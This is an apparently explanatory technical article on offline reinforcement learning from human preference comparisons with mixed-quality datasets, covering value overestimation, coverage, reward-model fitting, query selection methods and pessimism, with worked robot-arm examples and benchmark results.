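# Offline reinforcement learning from preference data with suboptimal datasets

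## Learning a policy from fixed data and comparisons

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible over time, usually by trial and error. In offline preference-based reinforcement learning, the algorithm instead learns from a fixed set of recordings, and the only sign of quality is which of two recordings someone preferred. It acts in the real environment only after it has finished learning.

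Interest in the problem comes from fields where experiments are slow, expensive or dangerous. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) name health care, education, driving and robotics in their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Such fields often have plenty of records, but the behaviour recorded is often mediocre. A dataset is suboptimal, or mixed-quality, when the behaviour in it is worse than the behaviour one wants. The central difficulty is to learn a policy that performs better than the recorded behaviour.

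### States, actions and values

For example, a laboratory might want a robot arm to move a cup from a table to a rack. It might have logs of runs with random motor movements, a half-trained controller, and an expert controller.

At each moment the arm is in a state s, which consists of its joint angles, its speeds and the position of the cup. The controller issues an action a, a set of motor commands, and physics produces the next state s′. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from one run, and a segment is a short stretch of a trajectory. The behaviour policy is the policy that produced the logs, which here is a mixture of three controllers.

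A reward r(s, a) is a number that measures the quality of one step, such as 1 when the cup reaches the rack and 0 otherwise. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a cup that reaches the rack ten steps from now adds 0.9^10, or about 0.35, to the return. Learning aims to find a policy with the highest possible expected return.

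The value function V(s) is the expected return when the arm starts in state s and follows the policy. A second value function, Q(s, a), is the expected return when the arm first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. V(s) is therefore the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy would take.

Both functions obey the Bellman equation, under which the value of a step equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. A Bellman backup turns this condition into an update. Q-learning, the best-known algorithm of the family, takes a recorded step from s to s′ and moves its estimate towards a target:

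Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum is over all actions a′ available in the next state. Motor commands vary continuously, so an algorithm cannot check every one. Actor–critic algorithms instead train a second network, the actor, to propose actions with high Q. With or without an actor, the target includes the algorithm's own estimate for the next state. This reuse of estimates, called bootstrapping, passes both reward information and errors backwards from the rack to the table.

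### Two datasets and one model of preference

In the preference version, the logs contain no rewards. Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, start with a fixed collection of trajectories, which may be random or come from several policies, and a person who compares a small number of pairs of segments cut from them. The learner therefore has a large set of unlabelled trajectories, with information about how the arm and the cup move, and a small set of labelled pairs, with information about what people want. Their method fits a reward model to the pairs, uses it to assign a reward to every recorded step, and passes the result to an ordinary offline algorithm.

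People use comparisons because numerical rewards are hard to supply. Someone scoring the arm by hand would have to weigh speed against spillage and grip force at every time step, using the same scale for every run. Shin and colleagues describe choosing the better of two short clips as typically much easier than providing fine-grained reward labels or near-optimal demonstrations. The clips also already exist, so the arm does not have to perform anything new. However, comparisons provide less information than numerical rewards, because a preference label records only which clip is better, not by how much or at which step it pulled ahead.

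To get from labels to numbers one needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all the work in this field adopts the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write R(A) for the total reward of segment A and R(B) for that of segment B. The model sets the probability that a person prefers A at

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = σ(R(A) − R(B))

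where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid function. If A has a total reward of 3 and B a total of 2, the difference is 1 and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), about 0.73. In a hundred such comparisons the model predicts some 73 votes for the better segment and 27 for the worse one. Totals of 103 and 102 would give exactly the same split, because only the difference enters.

### What the dataset labels mean

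Most experiments in the field use *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a public collection of simulated control tasks with recorded data, and researchers usually describe data quality by its dataset names. The datasets were made with soft actor-critic, a standard online algorithm. "Random" data come from a policy with random initial weights. "Medium" data are a million steps recorded from a partly trained policy, after training was stopped early. "Medium-replay" data are everything the algorithm stored before reaching the medium level. "Medium-expert" data mix expert and suboptimal data in equal amounts.

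Papers differ on how well a "medium" policy performs. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) puts it at about one third of expert performance, and *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) at about half. A dataset that is suboptimal as a whole can also contain runs that are close to expert level. For the medium-replay data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* lists an average return of 467 and a best return of 3,193. The expert data average 3,511, so the average medium-replay run earns 13% of the expert average and the best run earns 91%.

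Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to learn from a log, trains a policy to predict the recorded action in each recorded state, without using any reward. On mixed data, it reproduces the mixture. Fu and colleagues tested it on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, using a scale where 0 is the return of random actions and 100 is that of an expert. It scored 36.1 on the medium data and 35.8 on the medium-expert data, even though half of the latter came from an expert. On Hopper, however, the score rose from 29.0 to 111.9. Extra expert data can therefore help behavioural cloning, but the method has no way to distinguish the expert half from the rest.

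### Joining parts of different trajectories

A learner with value estimates can do more than pick out the good runs. Suppose the arm's logs contain two kinds of run. In the first, the arm carries the cup from the table to a tray and then knocks it over, for a return of 0. In the second, the cup starts on the tray and the arm lifts it onto the rack, for a reward of 1. No run takes the cup all the way from the table to the rack.

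Bellman backups can still recover the route from the table to the rack. At the tray, lifting towards the rack has a Q of 1 and the careless swing has a Q of 0, so the best value is 1. One step earlier, moving the cup from the table to the tray earns no immediate reward, so its Q is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A policy that follows these values carries the cup to the tray and then onto the rack, earning a higher return than any recorded run that started at the table. If the lift and the swing appear equally often in the data, a policy that copies the data will do each half the time, for an expected return of 0.45 from the table. Removing the failed runs before copying gives a worse result, because all the runs that start at the table are failures.

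Fu and colleagues call this ability stitching and built several tasks to test it. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze, using data from trips between other places. On one medium-sized maze, copying scored 0, while conservative Q-learning, a method that deliberately lowers the values of unfamiliar actions, scored 61.2. All the other offline methods in the comparison also scored 0, so having a value function does not guarantee stitching. The result was weaker in a kitchen task with a robot arm. No run in its "mixed" dataset completes the whole job, yet conservative Q-learning scored 51.0 and copying 47.5, or about two of the four subtasks each.

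Joining parts of different recorded trajectories also works with preference labels. Shin and colleagues took recordings of a simulated point-like robot travelling between random places on a grid and asked a person to favour segments that fitted a counter-clockwise orbit. After a small number of comparisons, the learned policy drove in orbits, although no recorded trajectory did.

### Why ordinary Q-learning fails on fixed data

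All of this depends on reliable value estimates, which are hard to get because the Q-learning target takes a maximum over actions. Suppose the arm reaches a state in which the logs lack ten of the possible motor commands. These are out-of-distribution actions, meaning actions that the dataset rarely or never contains in that state. Suppose all ten have a true value of 0, and the network's estimates of them are independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the backup uses the largest of the ten, which has an expected value of about 1.54.

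van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, simulated this situation for different numbers of actions and found that the bias grows as the choice widens. They also proved that it does not depend on Gaussian noise. If m actions have equal true values, and the estimates are right on average but have a mean squared error of C, then the largest estimate exceeds the truth by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For ten actions and C = 1 that floor is one third, and the errors have to fall in a very particular pattern to keep the bias so low.

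Bootstrapping then compounds the overestimation. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) showed in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* that the error of an estimate after one backup is at most the new error at that step plus γ times the largest expected error at the next one. In the example, assume that every state along the way offers ten such actions, and that the network's estimates for them rise with the values it has already learned. The first backup then passes on a bias of 0.9 × 1.54, or 1.39. The second passes on 0.9 × (1.39 + 1.54), or 2.63, and the third 3.75. After ten backups the bias is about 9, and it levels off at 0.9 × 1.54 / 0.1, close to 14, while the true value is still 0. Real networks will not match these assumptions exactly, but even with noise a tenth as large, the bias approaches 1.4, which is more than the cup task's single reward of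 1.

Overestimation would do no harm if it were equal everywhere, because the ranking of the actions would stay the same. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that in practice it differs between states and actions, and that bootstrapping spreads the wrong ranking. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates a threshold that Thrun and Schwartz found in 1993. If Q-learning overestimates values by γc, it fails to find the best policy whenever γ is greater than 1/(1 + c). At γ = 0.9, it fails for any c above 0.11.

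Online learning can correct overestimation. The arm tries the overvalued command, gets a poor result, and the new record lowers the estimate. Overestimation can even help there, since it leads the arm to explore new places. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, stress that this correction never happens with a fixed dataset. They trained two agents with the same actor–critic algorithm on the same stream of data from Hopper. One agent generated the data and the other only received them. The second did far worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while those of the first stayed stable. When the second agent was given expert data, it soon drifted to actions the expert had not taken, and its estimates diverged again.

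A larger dataset does not solve the problem either. Kumar and colleagues trained soft actor-critic offline on expert runs of HalfCheetah, varying the number of recorded steps. The policies earned negative returns although their estimated values were large and positive. More data did not close this gap, because additional expert steps add no information about actions the expert never took.

Double Q-learning is an established remedy for the bias that comes from taking a maximum over estimated values. It keeps two sets of estimates, chooses the action with one and reads its value from the other, so that an overestimate in the first set does not affect both the choice and the value. In van Hasselt and colleagues' simulation, where the two sets had independent errors, the bias vanished. The two sets are less separate in deep networks, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the usual implementation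 as only a partial mitigation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the method's success depends on the quality of the second estimate. This is a serious limit offline, because both estimates come from the same logs and neither is based on any evidence about actions missing from them.

### Coverage

How much these problems matter depends on coverage. A dataset covers a policy if it contains, often enough, the actions that policy would take in the states it would reach. The strongest requirement is that the data cover every possible policy. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) uses the game of Go to show how unrealistic this is, since some policy can reach almost any position. A weaker and more useful requirement is that the data cover one good policy. Theorists measure coverage with a number called concentrability, which grows as coverage gets worse.

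The data only needs to cover single steps, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives a small example of how much this reduces the amount of data required. Take a system with one state and two actions, and a behaviour policy that chooses each action with equal probability. Over 20 steps there are more than a million possible action sequences, so a method that needs recordings of whole matching trajectories needs an enormous log. A method that works state by state needs only a fair number of samples of each action. For the same reason, it can join the two halves of the cup's journey.

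The early D4RL scores for HalfCheetah show coverage and quality pulling apart. Fu and colleagues ran both copying and soft actor-critic on the four datasets, the latter without any of the safeguards that later methods add:

| Dataset | Copying | Soft actor-critic, offline |
|---|---|---|
| random | 2.1 | 30.5 |
| medium | 36.1 | −4.3 |
| medium-replay | 38.4 | −2.4 |
| medium-expert | 35.8 | 1.8 |

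The unprotected algorithm scored best on data from the worst behaviour policy, which acted at random. A plausible reason is that random behaviour leaves fewer actions unseen. Levine and colleagues note that no action is out-of-distribution when the behaviour policy picks all actions with equal probability. But the pattern does not always hold. The same algorithm scored only 11.3 and 4.1 on random data from the other two robots in the set, and it also did poorly on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, even though that data is varied.

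Copying also has a coverage problem, because a mistake takes the arm to a state that no log describes, where it makes further mistakes. Levine and colleagues restate a result for a copier that has the ideal action for every recorded state but still errs at a rate ε on such states. Over a run of H steps, the best possible upper bound on its number of mistakes grows as H²ε. If the copier could collect ideal actions for the states it visits itself, the bound would grow only as Hε. With an error rate of 1% and a run of 100 steps, H²ε is 100 mistakes and Hε is 1.

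Coverage also limits how much a learned policy can improve on the data. According to Che, where the logs cover only the behaviour policy, the realistic goal is to do about as well as that policy. This is compatible with joining, because the combined logs in the cup example cover each step of the route from table to tray to rack, even though no single run followed the whole route. But no algorithm can establish from these logs the value of a better grip that none of the three controllers tried.

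With preference data, the reward in the backup is also an estimate, fitted to a small number of comparisons, so it can be wrong for the same state-action pairs as the value estimates. Researchers have three main ways to limit the effect of these errors on the policy. Pessimism lowers the estimated reward or value of actions for which the data give little evidence, so that the maximum stops favouring them. A behaviour constraint keeps the learned policy close to the behaviour policy, so that backups seldom involve unseen actions. A trust region limits how far one update may move the policy from its previous version, whether or not that version is close to the data.

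## Estimating a reward from comparisons

Most methods in this field fit a reward model to the labelled pairs before they learn a policy.

### Fitting the reward model

The procedure starts by cutting pairs of equally long segments from the recorded trajectories. A person watches each pair and picks the better segment or declares a tie. The label y is 1 if the person prefers segment A, 0 if the person prefers B, and 0.5 for a tie.

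The reward model r̂ is a neural network that takes a state and an action and returns a number. Adding its outputs over a segment gives an estimated total, and the Bradley–Terry model converts the two totals into P(A), the predicted probability that the person prefers A. Training adjusts the network to minimise the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labelled pairs:

L = −Σ [ y · log P(A) + (1 − y) · log(1 − P(A)) ]

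Minimising this loss makes the observed labels as likely as possible. If the person chose A and the model gave A a probability of 0.73, the pair adds −log 0.73, or 0.31, to the loss. If the model had given A only 0.27, the pair would add 1.31. Training raises A's total and lowers B's, and the gradient on each total is equal in size to the probability the model gave B. Because the totals are plain sums, the reward at every step in A and B gets a gradient of that same size.

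Finally, the fitted network assigns a reward to every transition in the unlabelled dataset, and an offline algorithm learns a policy from these rewards and transitions. The labels cover very little of that dataset. Ten labelled pairs of 50-step segments contain at most 1,000 different steps, so in a dataset of a million steps the network has to extrapolate to at least 99.9% of them.

### What the labels leave open

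The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two segments' total rewards, so labels on equally long segments cannot be used to identify a constant added to every step's reward. Adding c to the reward of every step raises the totals of two H-step segments by cH each and leaves the predicted probabilities the same, but it can change which policy is best.

Suppose the robot arm has the cup on the tray. It can place the cup on the rack, which earns 1 and ends the run, or hold still, which earns 0. With these rewards it should place the cup at once. Now add 0.5 to every step. A segment that holds still and then places the cup totals 2 instead of 1, and a segment that holds still twice totals 1 instead of 0. The difference is still 1, so the model still predicts that 73% of votes go to the segment that ends on the rack. But placing the cup at once earns 1.5, while holding still forever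 earns a discounted total of 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5, so the best policy under the new reward never finishes the task.

A constant that is too low also causes harm. Suppose the arm is at the table and can drop the cup, which ends the run with a true reward of 0. If we subtract 2 from the reward at every step, dropping the cup earns −2, while carrying it to the tray and placing it on the rack earns −2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −2.9, so the best policy is to drop it. In this example, any constant between −1 and 1/9 leaves the best policy unchanged, but the labels contain no information about whether the fitted reward's constant lies in that range. The constant depends instead on factors such as the network's output range or initial weights.

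The constant is harmless when all runs last equally long, because every policy then gains the same amount. When run lengths vary, it can help. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, point out that a constant positive reward favours longer trajectories. In a task where a fall ends the run, this alone encourages a robot to stay upright.

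*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves that even infinitely many comparisons based on summed reward may fail to identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. This can happen when runs from the same state differ in length (as in the cup example), when segments have only one step, or when the labels contain no noise.

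Noise in the comparisons can help in estimating a reward because, under the Bradley–Terry model, the share of dissenting votes provides information about the size of the reward as well as the order of the outcomes. Suppose a spill is worth 0, a cup left on the tray 1, and a cup on the rack either 1.5 or 3. A person who never makes mistakes ranks the three outcomes the same way in both cases, but the size of the reward can change which action is best. If a fast swing puts the cup on the rack half the time and spills it otherwise, the swing is worth 0.75 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, so it is better than leaving the cup on the tray only in the second case.

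Error-free labels also put no limit on the fitted gap between two segments' total rewards. If segment A beats segment B every time, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the final gap depends on when training stops. Many benchmark experiments use error-free labels, generated by a script that compares the true rewards and always picks the segment with the higher total.

Near-certain preferences cause a milder version of the problem. A gap of 5 between two totals gives the better segment 99.33% of the votes, and a gap of 6 gives it 99.75%. Distinguishing the two gaps requires detecting a difference of about four votes in 1,000.

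Theorists express this with a factor κ, the largest value of 1/σ′(x) over all possible gaps x, where σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid. The value of 1/σ′(x) is 4 for a gap of 0, about 150 for a gap of 5, and about 22,000 for a gap of 10. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) bound the loss of return due to reward errors by a term proportional to κ/√N for N labels, apart from a logarithmic factor. The number of labels that guarantees a given accuracy therefore grows roughly as κ². This is a worst case, and real tasks may need far fewer labels, but it suggests that long segments can require more labels because their totals can lie further apart.

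### Dividing the credit within a segment

A label applies to a whole segment, and many sets of step rewards have the same total. Suppose that in every labelled segment where the arm grips the cup, it also lifts the cup onto the rack. A reward of 0 for the grip and 1 for the lift then fits the labels as well as 0.5 for each.

The two rewards can lead to very different policies. If the grip earns 0.5, an arm that repeatedly grips and lets go collects 0.5 every other step, for a return of 0.5 / (1 − 0.81), or 2.63. Gripping and lifting, which ends the run, returns only 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. Only segments in which the arm grips without lifting can rule this reward out. Failed runs contain such segments and expert runs rarely do, so mixed-quality data can be better than expert data for learning the reward.

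Shorter segments narrow down which step mattered, but they show people less of the arm's task. How much context people need depends on what they judge when they compare two segments.

### What people judge

The standard model makes two assumptions about the person: that each step has a value that depends only on the current state and action, and that the person adds these values with equal weight. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, drop both. Their reward for step t depends on everything in the segment up to t, and a weight w_t measures how much that step counts in the judgement. The score of a segment, which replaces the plain sum in the Bradley–Terry formula, is

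w₁r̂₁ + w₂r̂₂ + … + w_H r̂_H

A transformer, the type of network used in language models, computes both parts. One set of layers produces each step's reward without using later steps. A final layer uses the whole segment to produce the weights, which add up to 1. In one maze segment the weight rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal, and in another when it flipped over.

The authors labelled the pairs themselves, with 100 comparisons for each medium-sized AntMaze dataset and 1,000 for each large one. They trained policies with implicit Q-learning, an offline algorithm that avoids evaluating unseen actions. Averaged over four AntMaze datasets, the policies scored 20.2 with the standard reward model, 49.4 with Preference Transformer and 58.8 with the true rewards. They scored 24.3 with an older recurrent network, whose rewards also depend on history but are weighted equally. Making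 rewards depend on history therefore helped little by itself in these mazes, although the comparison cannot separate the effect of the weights from that of the transformer.

The advantage also varied by task. On medium-replay data from Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the standard model scored 72.1 and Preference Transformer 71.3. History matters most when the goal depends on what happened earlier. Kim and colleagues used Preference Transformer with 300 comparisons to teach the one-legged Hopper to do double backflips, which the standard model failed to do because the task requires a reward that counts rotations.

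When Kim and colleagues score the dataset, they keep the rewards r̂_t but discard the weights, so the policy maximises a different quantity from the one fitted to the labels. The policy also chooses actions from the current state alone, although its reward depends on earlier states.

Knox and colleagues question a different assumption, that people look only at what happens during the clip. They propose that people judge regret, meaning how far the actions fall short of the best possible ones. Let V* and Q* be the value functions of an optimal policy. The regret of a segment is the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over its steps, and the probability that a person prefers A is

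P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A))

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. One segment shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. The steps towards the goal have no regret. The steps away have a regret of 4, because the robot has taken two steps and needs two more to return to where it started. The regret model therefore predicts that the first segment gets 98% of votes.

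Knox and colleagues prove that, with infinitely many comparisons of every kind, the regret model identifies a reward function with the correct set of optimal policies. The unknown constant disappears because V* includes what happens after the clip, such as whether the run ends. In their simple grid-world experiment with human participants, regret also predicted the labels better than summed reward did, and the resulting policies tended to fit people's wishes better.

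The regret model has drawbacks. It assumes that people can recognise good actions, which is doubtful for tasks they do not know well. It also requires the optimal value functions of the reward being fitted, and these change with every training update. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) also reports that regret fits human labels better, but still describes summed reward as appealing because it is simpler and much existing research builds on it.

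*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by summed reward. The learner then fits the optimal advantage, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), and treats it as a reward. This is harmless if the estimates are exact, because the best action in each state has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one, so only an optimal policy gets the maximum return of 0. But the summed-reward fit still doesn't determine the constant added to every value. With the cup on the tray, placing it has an advantage of 0 and holding still has one of −0.1. If the fitted values are all too high by more than 1/9, holding still forever is again the best policy.

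### Ranking several segments at once

Comparing every pair separately wastes information, because preferences are usually consistent. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, we can infer that they prefer A to C. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) introduces LiRE, a method that uses this to build a ranked list of segments. LiRE compares each new segment with one in the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the remaining half, and so on until it finds the right place. It then trains the reward model on pairs taken from the whole list.

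Ranking 16 segments this way takes at most 49 comparisons and yields 120 ordered pairs. The saving is small for short lists, since ranking five segments takes up to eight comparisons and yields ten pairs. A list also contains some information about the size of preferences, because the gap between first and third place must be larger than the gap between first and second. However, a wrong answer early in the search can put a segment far from its proper place, which makes many of the inferred pairs wrong.

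*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested LiRE on ten simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. LiRE averaged 60.5, while Preference Transformer with ordinary pairs averaged 31.5.

### Asking about pairs on which reward models disagree

Another way to save labels is to choose more useful pairs. In their 2021 paper and its expanded 2023 version, Shin and colleagues train seven reward models on the same labels, starting from different random weights. They draw many candidate pairs from the recorded data and use each model to predict which of the two segments, A or B, is better. If a fraction p of the models predicts A, the disagreement is p(1 − p). This is zero when all seven predictions match and highest, at 0.245, when they split four to three. A person labels the pair with the highest disagreement, the models train on the new label, and the process repeats.

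Tests of the rule used Maze2D, in which a ball has to reach a target in a maze, and data from random behaviour in HalfCheetah. A script supplied the labels. The scores below are averages of three runs, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained offline with the true rewards scores 100.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Random pairs | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Umaze | 10 | 78.2 | 93.5 |
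| Maze2D-Medium | 15 | 71.6 | 86.4 |
| HalfCheetah-random | 200 | 96.1 | 113.7 |

The HalfCheetah result is weaker than it looks. Shin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that 150 comparisons were enough to match the true rewards, but in their 2023 version they concluded that they were not. A score of 100 also stands for a return of only 11, while conservative Q-learning with the true rewards reached a return of 3,141 on the same data. A policy trained with every reward set to zero would score 80.

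The maze results depend on the offline algorithm. The scores in the table come from advantage-weighted regression, which copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those followed by high returns. With conservative Q-learning, disagreement queries scored 54.8 and 33.1 on the two mazes, while random pairs scored 87.0 and 41.1.

The rule didn't help much with real people either. Six participants each labelled 100 random pairs from the medium maze, and the researchers trained on 15 labels chosen from each set. The average return was 119.8 when the labels were chosen at random and 117.3 when they were chosen by disagreement, compared with 134.6 with the true rewards. The researchers suggest that 100 pairs are too few to choose from. With either method, 15 human comparisons were enough to get fairly close to the true-reward result.

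### Asking about simulated behaviour

Recorded segments may not include the comparison needed to estimate the reward. Pace and colleagues give an example in which every recorded trajectory passes through the same bad state, so its penalty lowers both totals in a pair and the labels give little information about it. Their method, Sim-OPRL, instead shows the person simulated trajectories, including some that avoid the bad state. It needed about 4 labels to get within 20 points of the best possible score of 100, while disagreement queries on recorded data needed 30.

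Sim-OPRL first uses the recorded data to train several environment models, which predict how actions change the state. It also trains several reward models on the labels collected so far. For each reward model, it finds a policy that does well in simulation, with a penalty wherever the environment models disagree. It then simulates these policies and picks the two trajectories whose ranking is most uncertain for a person to compare. The method therefore explores any policy that might be best (optimism about rewards) while avoiding states that the data describe poorly (pessimism about the environment).

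When people label recorded trajectories, the error bound contains a concentrability coefficient for the reward, which can be very large because it concerns whole trajectories. When people instead label simulated trajectories from plausibly optimal policies, Pace and colleagues prove a bound without this coefficient. Their bound still depends on how well the data cover the steps an optimal policy would take, since the simulator comes from the same data.

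Data quality therefore affects how many labels are needed. The table gives the number needed to come within 20 points of the best possible score on three HalfCheetah datasets.

| Data | Random recorded pairs | Disagreement on recorded pairs | Sim-OPRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 108 | 71 | 50 |
| medium | 63 | 49 | 36 |
| medium-expert | 47 | 45 | 30 |

All three methods needed more labels when the behaviour policy was worse, although for Sim-OPRL the difference between medium and medium-expert data was within the margin of error. With 30 labels, Sim-OPRL scored 49 on random data, 69 on medium data and 80 on medium-expert data.

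One explanation comes from the theory, in which the number of labels required grows as 1/(ε − ε_T)², where ε is the total allowed loss and ε_T is the loss caused by simulator errors. With an allowed loss of 20 points, a simulator whose errors cause a loss of 15 leaves 5 points for reward error, and one whose errors cause a loss of 5 leaves 15. The worse simulator therefore requires nine times as many labels.

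In a small artificial task, Pace and colleagues found that fully optimal data made the reward hard to learn, because every trajectory contained the same states and actions, leaving no differences to compare.

A script labelled the trajectories in all these experiments. If people did the labelling, using simulated clips would mean that nobody had to view sensitive records, such as those of hospital patients. But a person can judge a simulated clip only if it looks realistic, and the experiments do not test this.

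### Asking about differences in value

Yang and colleagues argue that many uncertain rewards are not worth collecting labels for. For example, two actions might end a run with an unknown reward between −1 and 1, while two others lead to states with a high return. Reward models disagree most about the first two actions, but a label comparing them is useless because no good policy would take either.

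Their method, OPRIDE, therefore looks at disagreement about long-term value. It trains two reward models and uses each to train its own value function, V₁ and V₂. It then picks the two recorded trajectories, A and B, that maximise

| (V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B)) |

For example, if V₁ gives 8 to A and 4 to B, while V₂ gives 3 to A and 6 to B, the result is |5 − (−2)| = 7. V₁ rates A higher by 4 and V₂ rates B higher by 3, so the label will contradict one of them. If V₂ instead gave 3 to A and −1 to B, both would rate A higher by 4 and the result would be 0. The rule thus ignores a constant difference between the two value functions, which a comparison could not detect.

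Yang and colleagues tested OPRIDE with ten comparisons per task. Their Meta-World datasets were mostly poor. Of 1,000 trajectories, 50 came from a noisy scripted controller and 950 from a version of it that took random actions 80% of the time. Over ten tasks, OPRIDE's scores average 67.3, though the paper reports an average of 65.3. Disagreement queries averaged 30.4, and information-directed reward learning, an earlier method that also chooses queries for what they reveal about the best policy, averaged 57.0. OPRIDE's lead was smaller on six AntMaze datasets, where it averaged 56.8, compared with 27.1 for disagreement queries and 52.8 for information-directed reward learning.

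One experiment on seven Meta-World tasks changed only the query rule. OPRIDE's rule averaged 83.5, compared with 58.1 for random pairs and 56.8 for reward disagreement. Most of the advantage came from two tasks. On one of them, inserting a peg, OPRIDE's rule scored 79.0 and random pairs scored 13.8. On a simple reaching task, the scores were 88.0 and 83.3.

Ten comparisons were not always enough for OPRIDE. On a hammering task, its score rose from 50.3 with ten comparisons to 75.9 with twenty, then levelled off at about 80. A high score does not always mean that the labels helped. On a pushing task, OPRIDE scored 59.1, but the same offline algorithm scored 57.5 with every reward set to zero. OPRIDE also worked with human labels in five Atari games, where 15 people each made 50 comparisons per game. In Breakout, it scored 256.7, compared with 153.7 for information-directed reward learning.

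When training the policy on the fitted rewards, OPRIDE also lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7 for the 30% of transitions in each batch on which the estimates of Q vary most. These uncertain transitions then pass back only 70% of the next state's value, which limits how far an overestimate can spread.

The results depend on how far the discount factor is reduced. On a bin-picking task, the score was 93.3 with a factor of 0.7, but 72.1 with 0.5 and 70.9 with 0.95. Yang and colleagues also report that lowering the discount factor works much better than penalising uncertain rewards directly. However, their reward-penalty scores exactly match those of an earlier run that used random pairs on all seven tasks, so the comparison appears to reflect the query rule as well as the penalty.

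Lowering the discount factor is pessimistic only if the value of the next state is positive. If that value is −10, multiplying by 0.7 instead of 0.99 raises the estimate from −9.9 to −7 and makes the uncertain action look better. Yang and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, which rules out negative values. But comparisons do not determine the additive constant in a fitted reward, so the designer has to enforce that range.

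## Why a learned reward needs pessimism

Suppose the robot arm can grip a cup in three ways, A, B and C. People compared A with B 1,000 times and preferred A in 700 cases. They compared C with B only once, and preferred C.

Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so we can set B's reward to 0. The likelihood is then highest when σ(r_A) = 0.7, which gives A a reward of log(7/3), or about 0.85. C has won its only comparison, so the likelihood keeps rising as C's reward increases, and training pushes that reward to whatever upper limit the designer has set. If rewards must lie between −5 and 5, C gets 5. A greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimated reward, then picks C because of one comparison.

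A more cautious policy ranks the grips by a lower confidence bound, the lowest reward reasonably consistent with the labels. The standard error of A's estimate is 1/√(1,000 × 0.7 × 0.3), or 0.07, so A's one-sided 95% bound is 0.73. C's bound is the reward at which it would have a 5% chance of winning a single comparison with B, so σ(r_C) = 0.05 and the bound is −2.94. The cautious policy picks A because its bound is higher.

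If C's true reward is −1, C wins its one comparison with B 27% of the time, and the greedy policy then loses 1.85 by choosing it. The average loss is 0.50, and more comparisons between A and B would not reduce it. With ten such grips, each compared once with B, the chance that at least one wins is 96%. The same selection effect makes Q-learning overestimate values.

### What a lower bound guarantees

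Jiang and Xie give a short argument for ranking options by their lower bounds. Write R for an option's true reward and R⁻ for its lower bound. If the bounds are valid, the chosen option's true reward is at least its own R⁻. That is at least R⁻(A), because the policy chose the option with the highest bound. It follows that

R(A) − R(chosen) ≤ R(A) − R⁻(A)

The loss relative to A is therefore no larger than the amount by which the bound underestimates A. If A's true reward is 0.85, the loss is at most about 0.11, however badly the data describe C. The same argument applies to every other option, so the policy does nearly as well as any option that the data describe well. A greedy policy has no such guarantee unless every estimate is accurate, because an error in any one can determine which option it picks.

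This difference can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Jiang and Xie describe a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to its own branch. With two actions and ten steps, there are 1,024 branches, so even in the best possible dataset, some branch gets at most 1/1,024 of the data. A greedy method needs good data on every branch, while a pessimistic method needs it only on the branch whose performance it is meant to match.

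Pessimism loses reward when an option with little data is good. If C's true reward is 3, C wins its comparison 95% of the time, but the pessimistic policy still picks A and earns 2.15 less than it would by picking C.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

A learner cannot test every motor command or every possible sentence, so it has to use what it learns about some to estimate the rewards of others. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) do this by describing each state-action pair with a list of d numbers, called features and written φ(s, a). They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, θ·φ(s, a), with unknown weights θ. They start with problems that last a single step.

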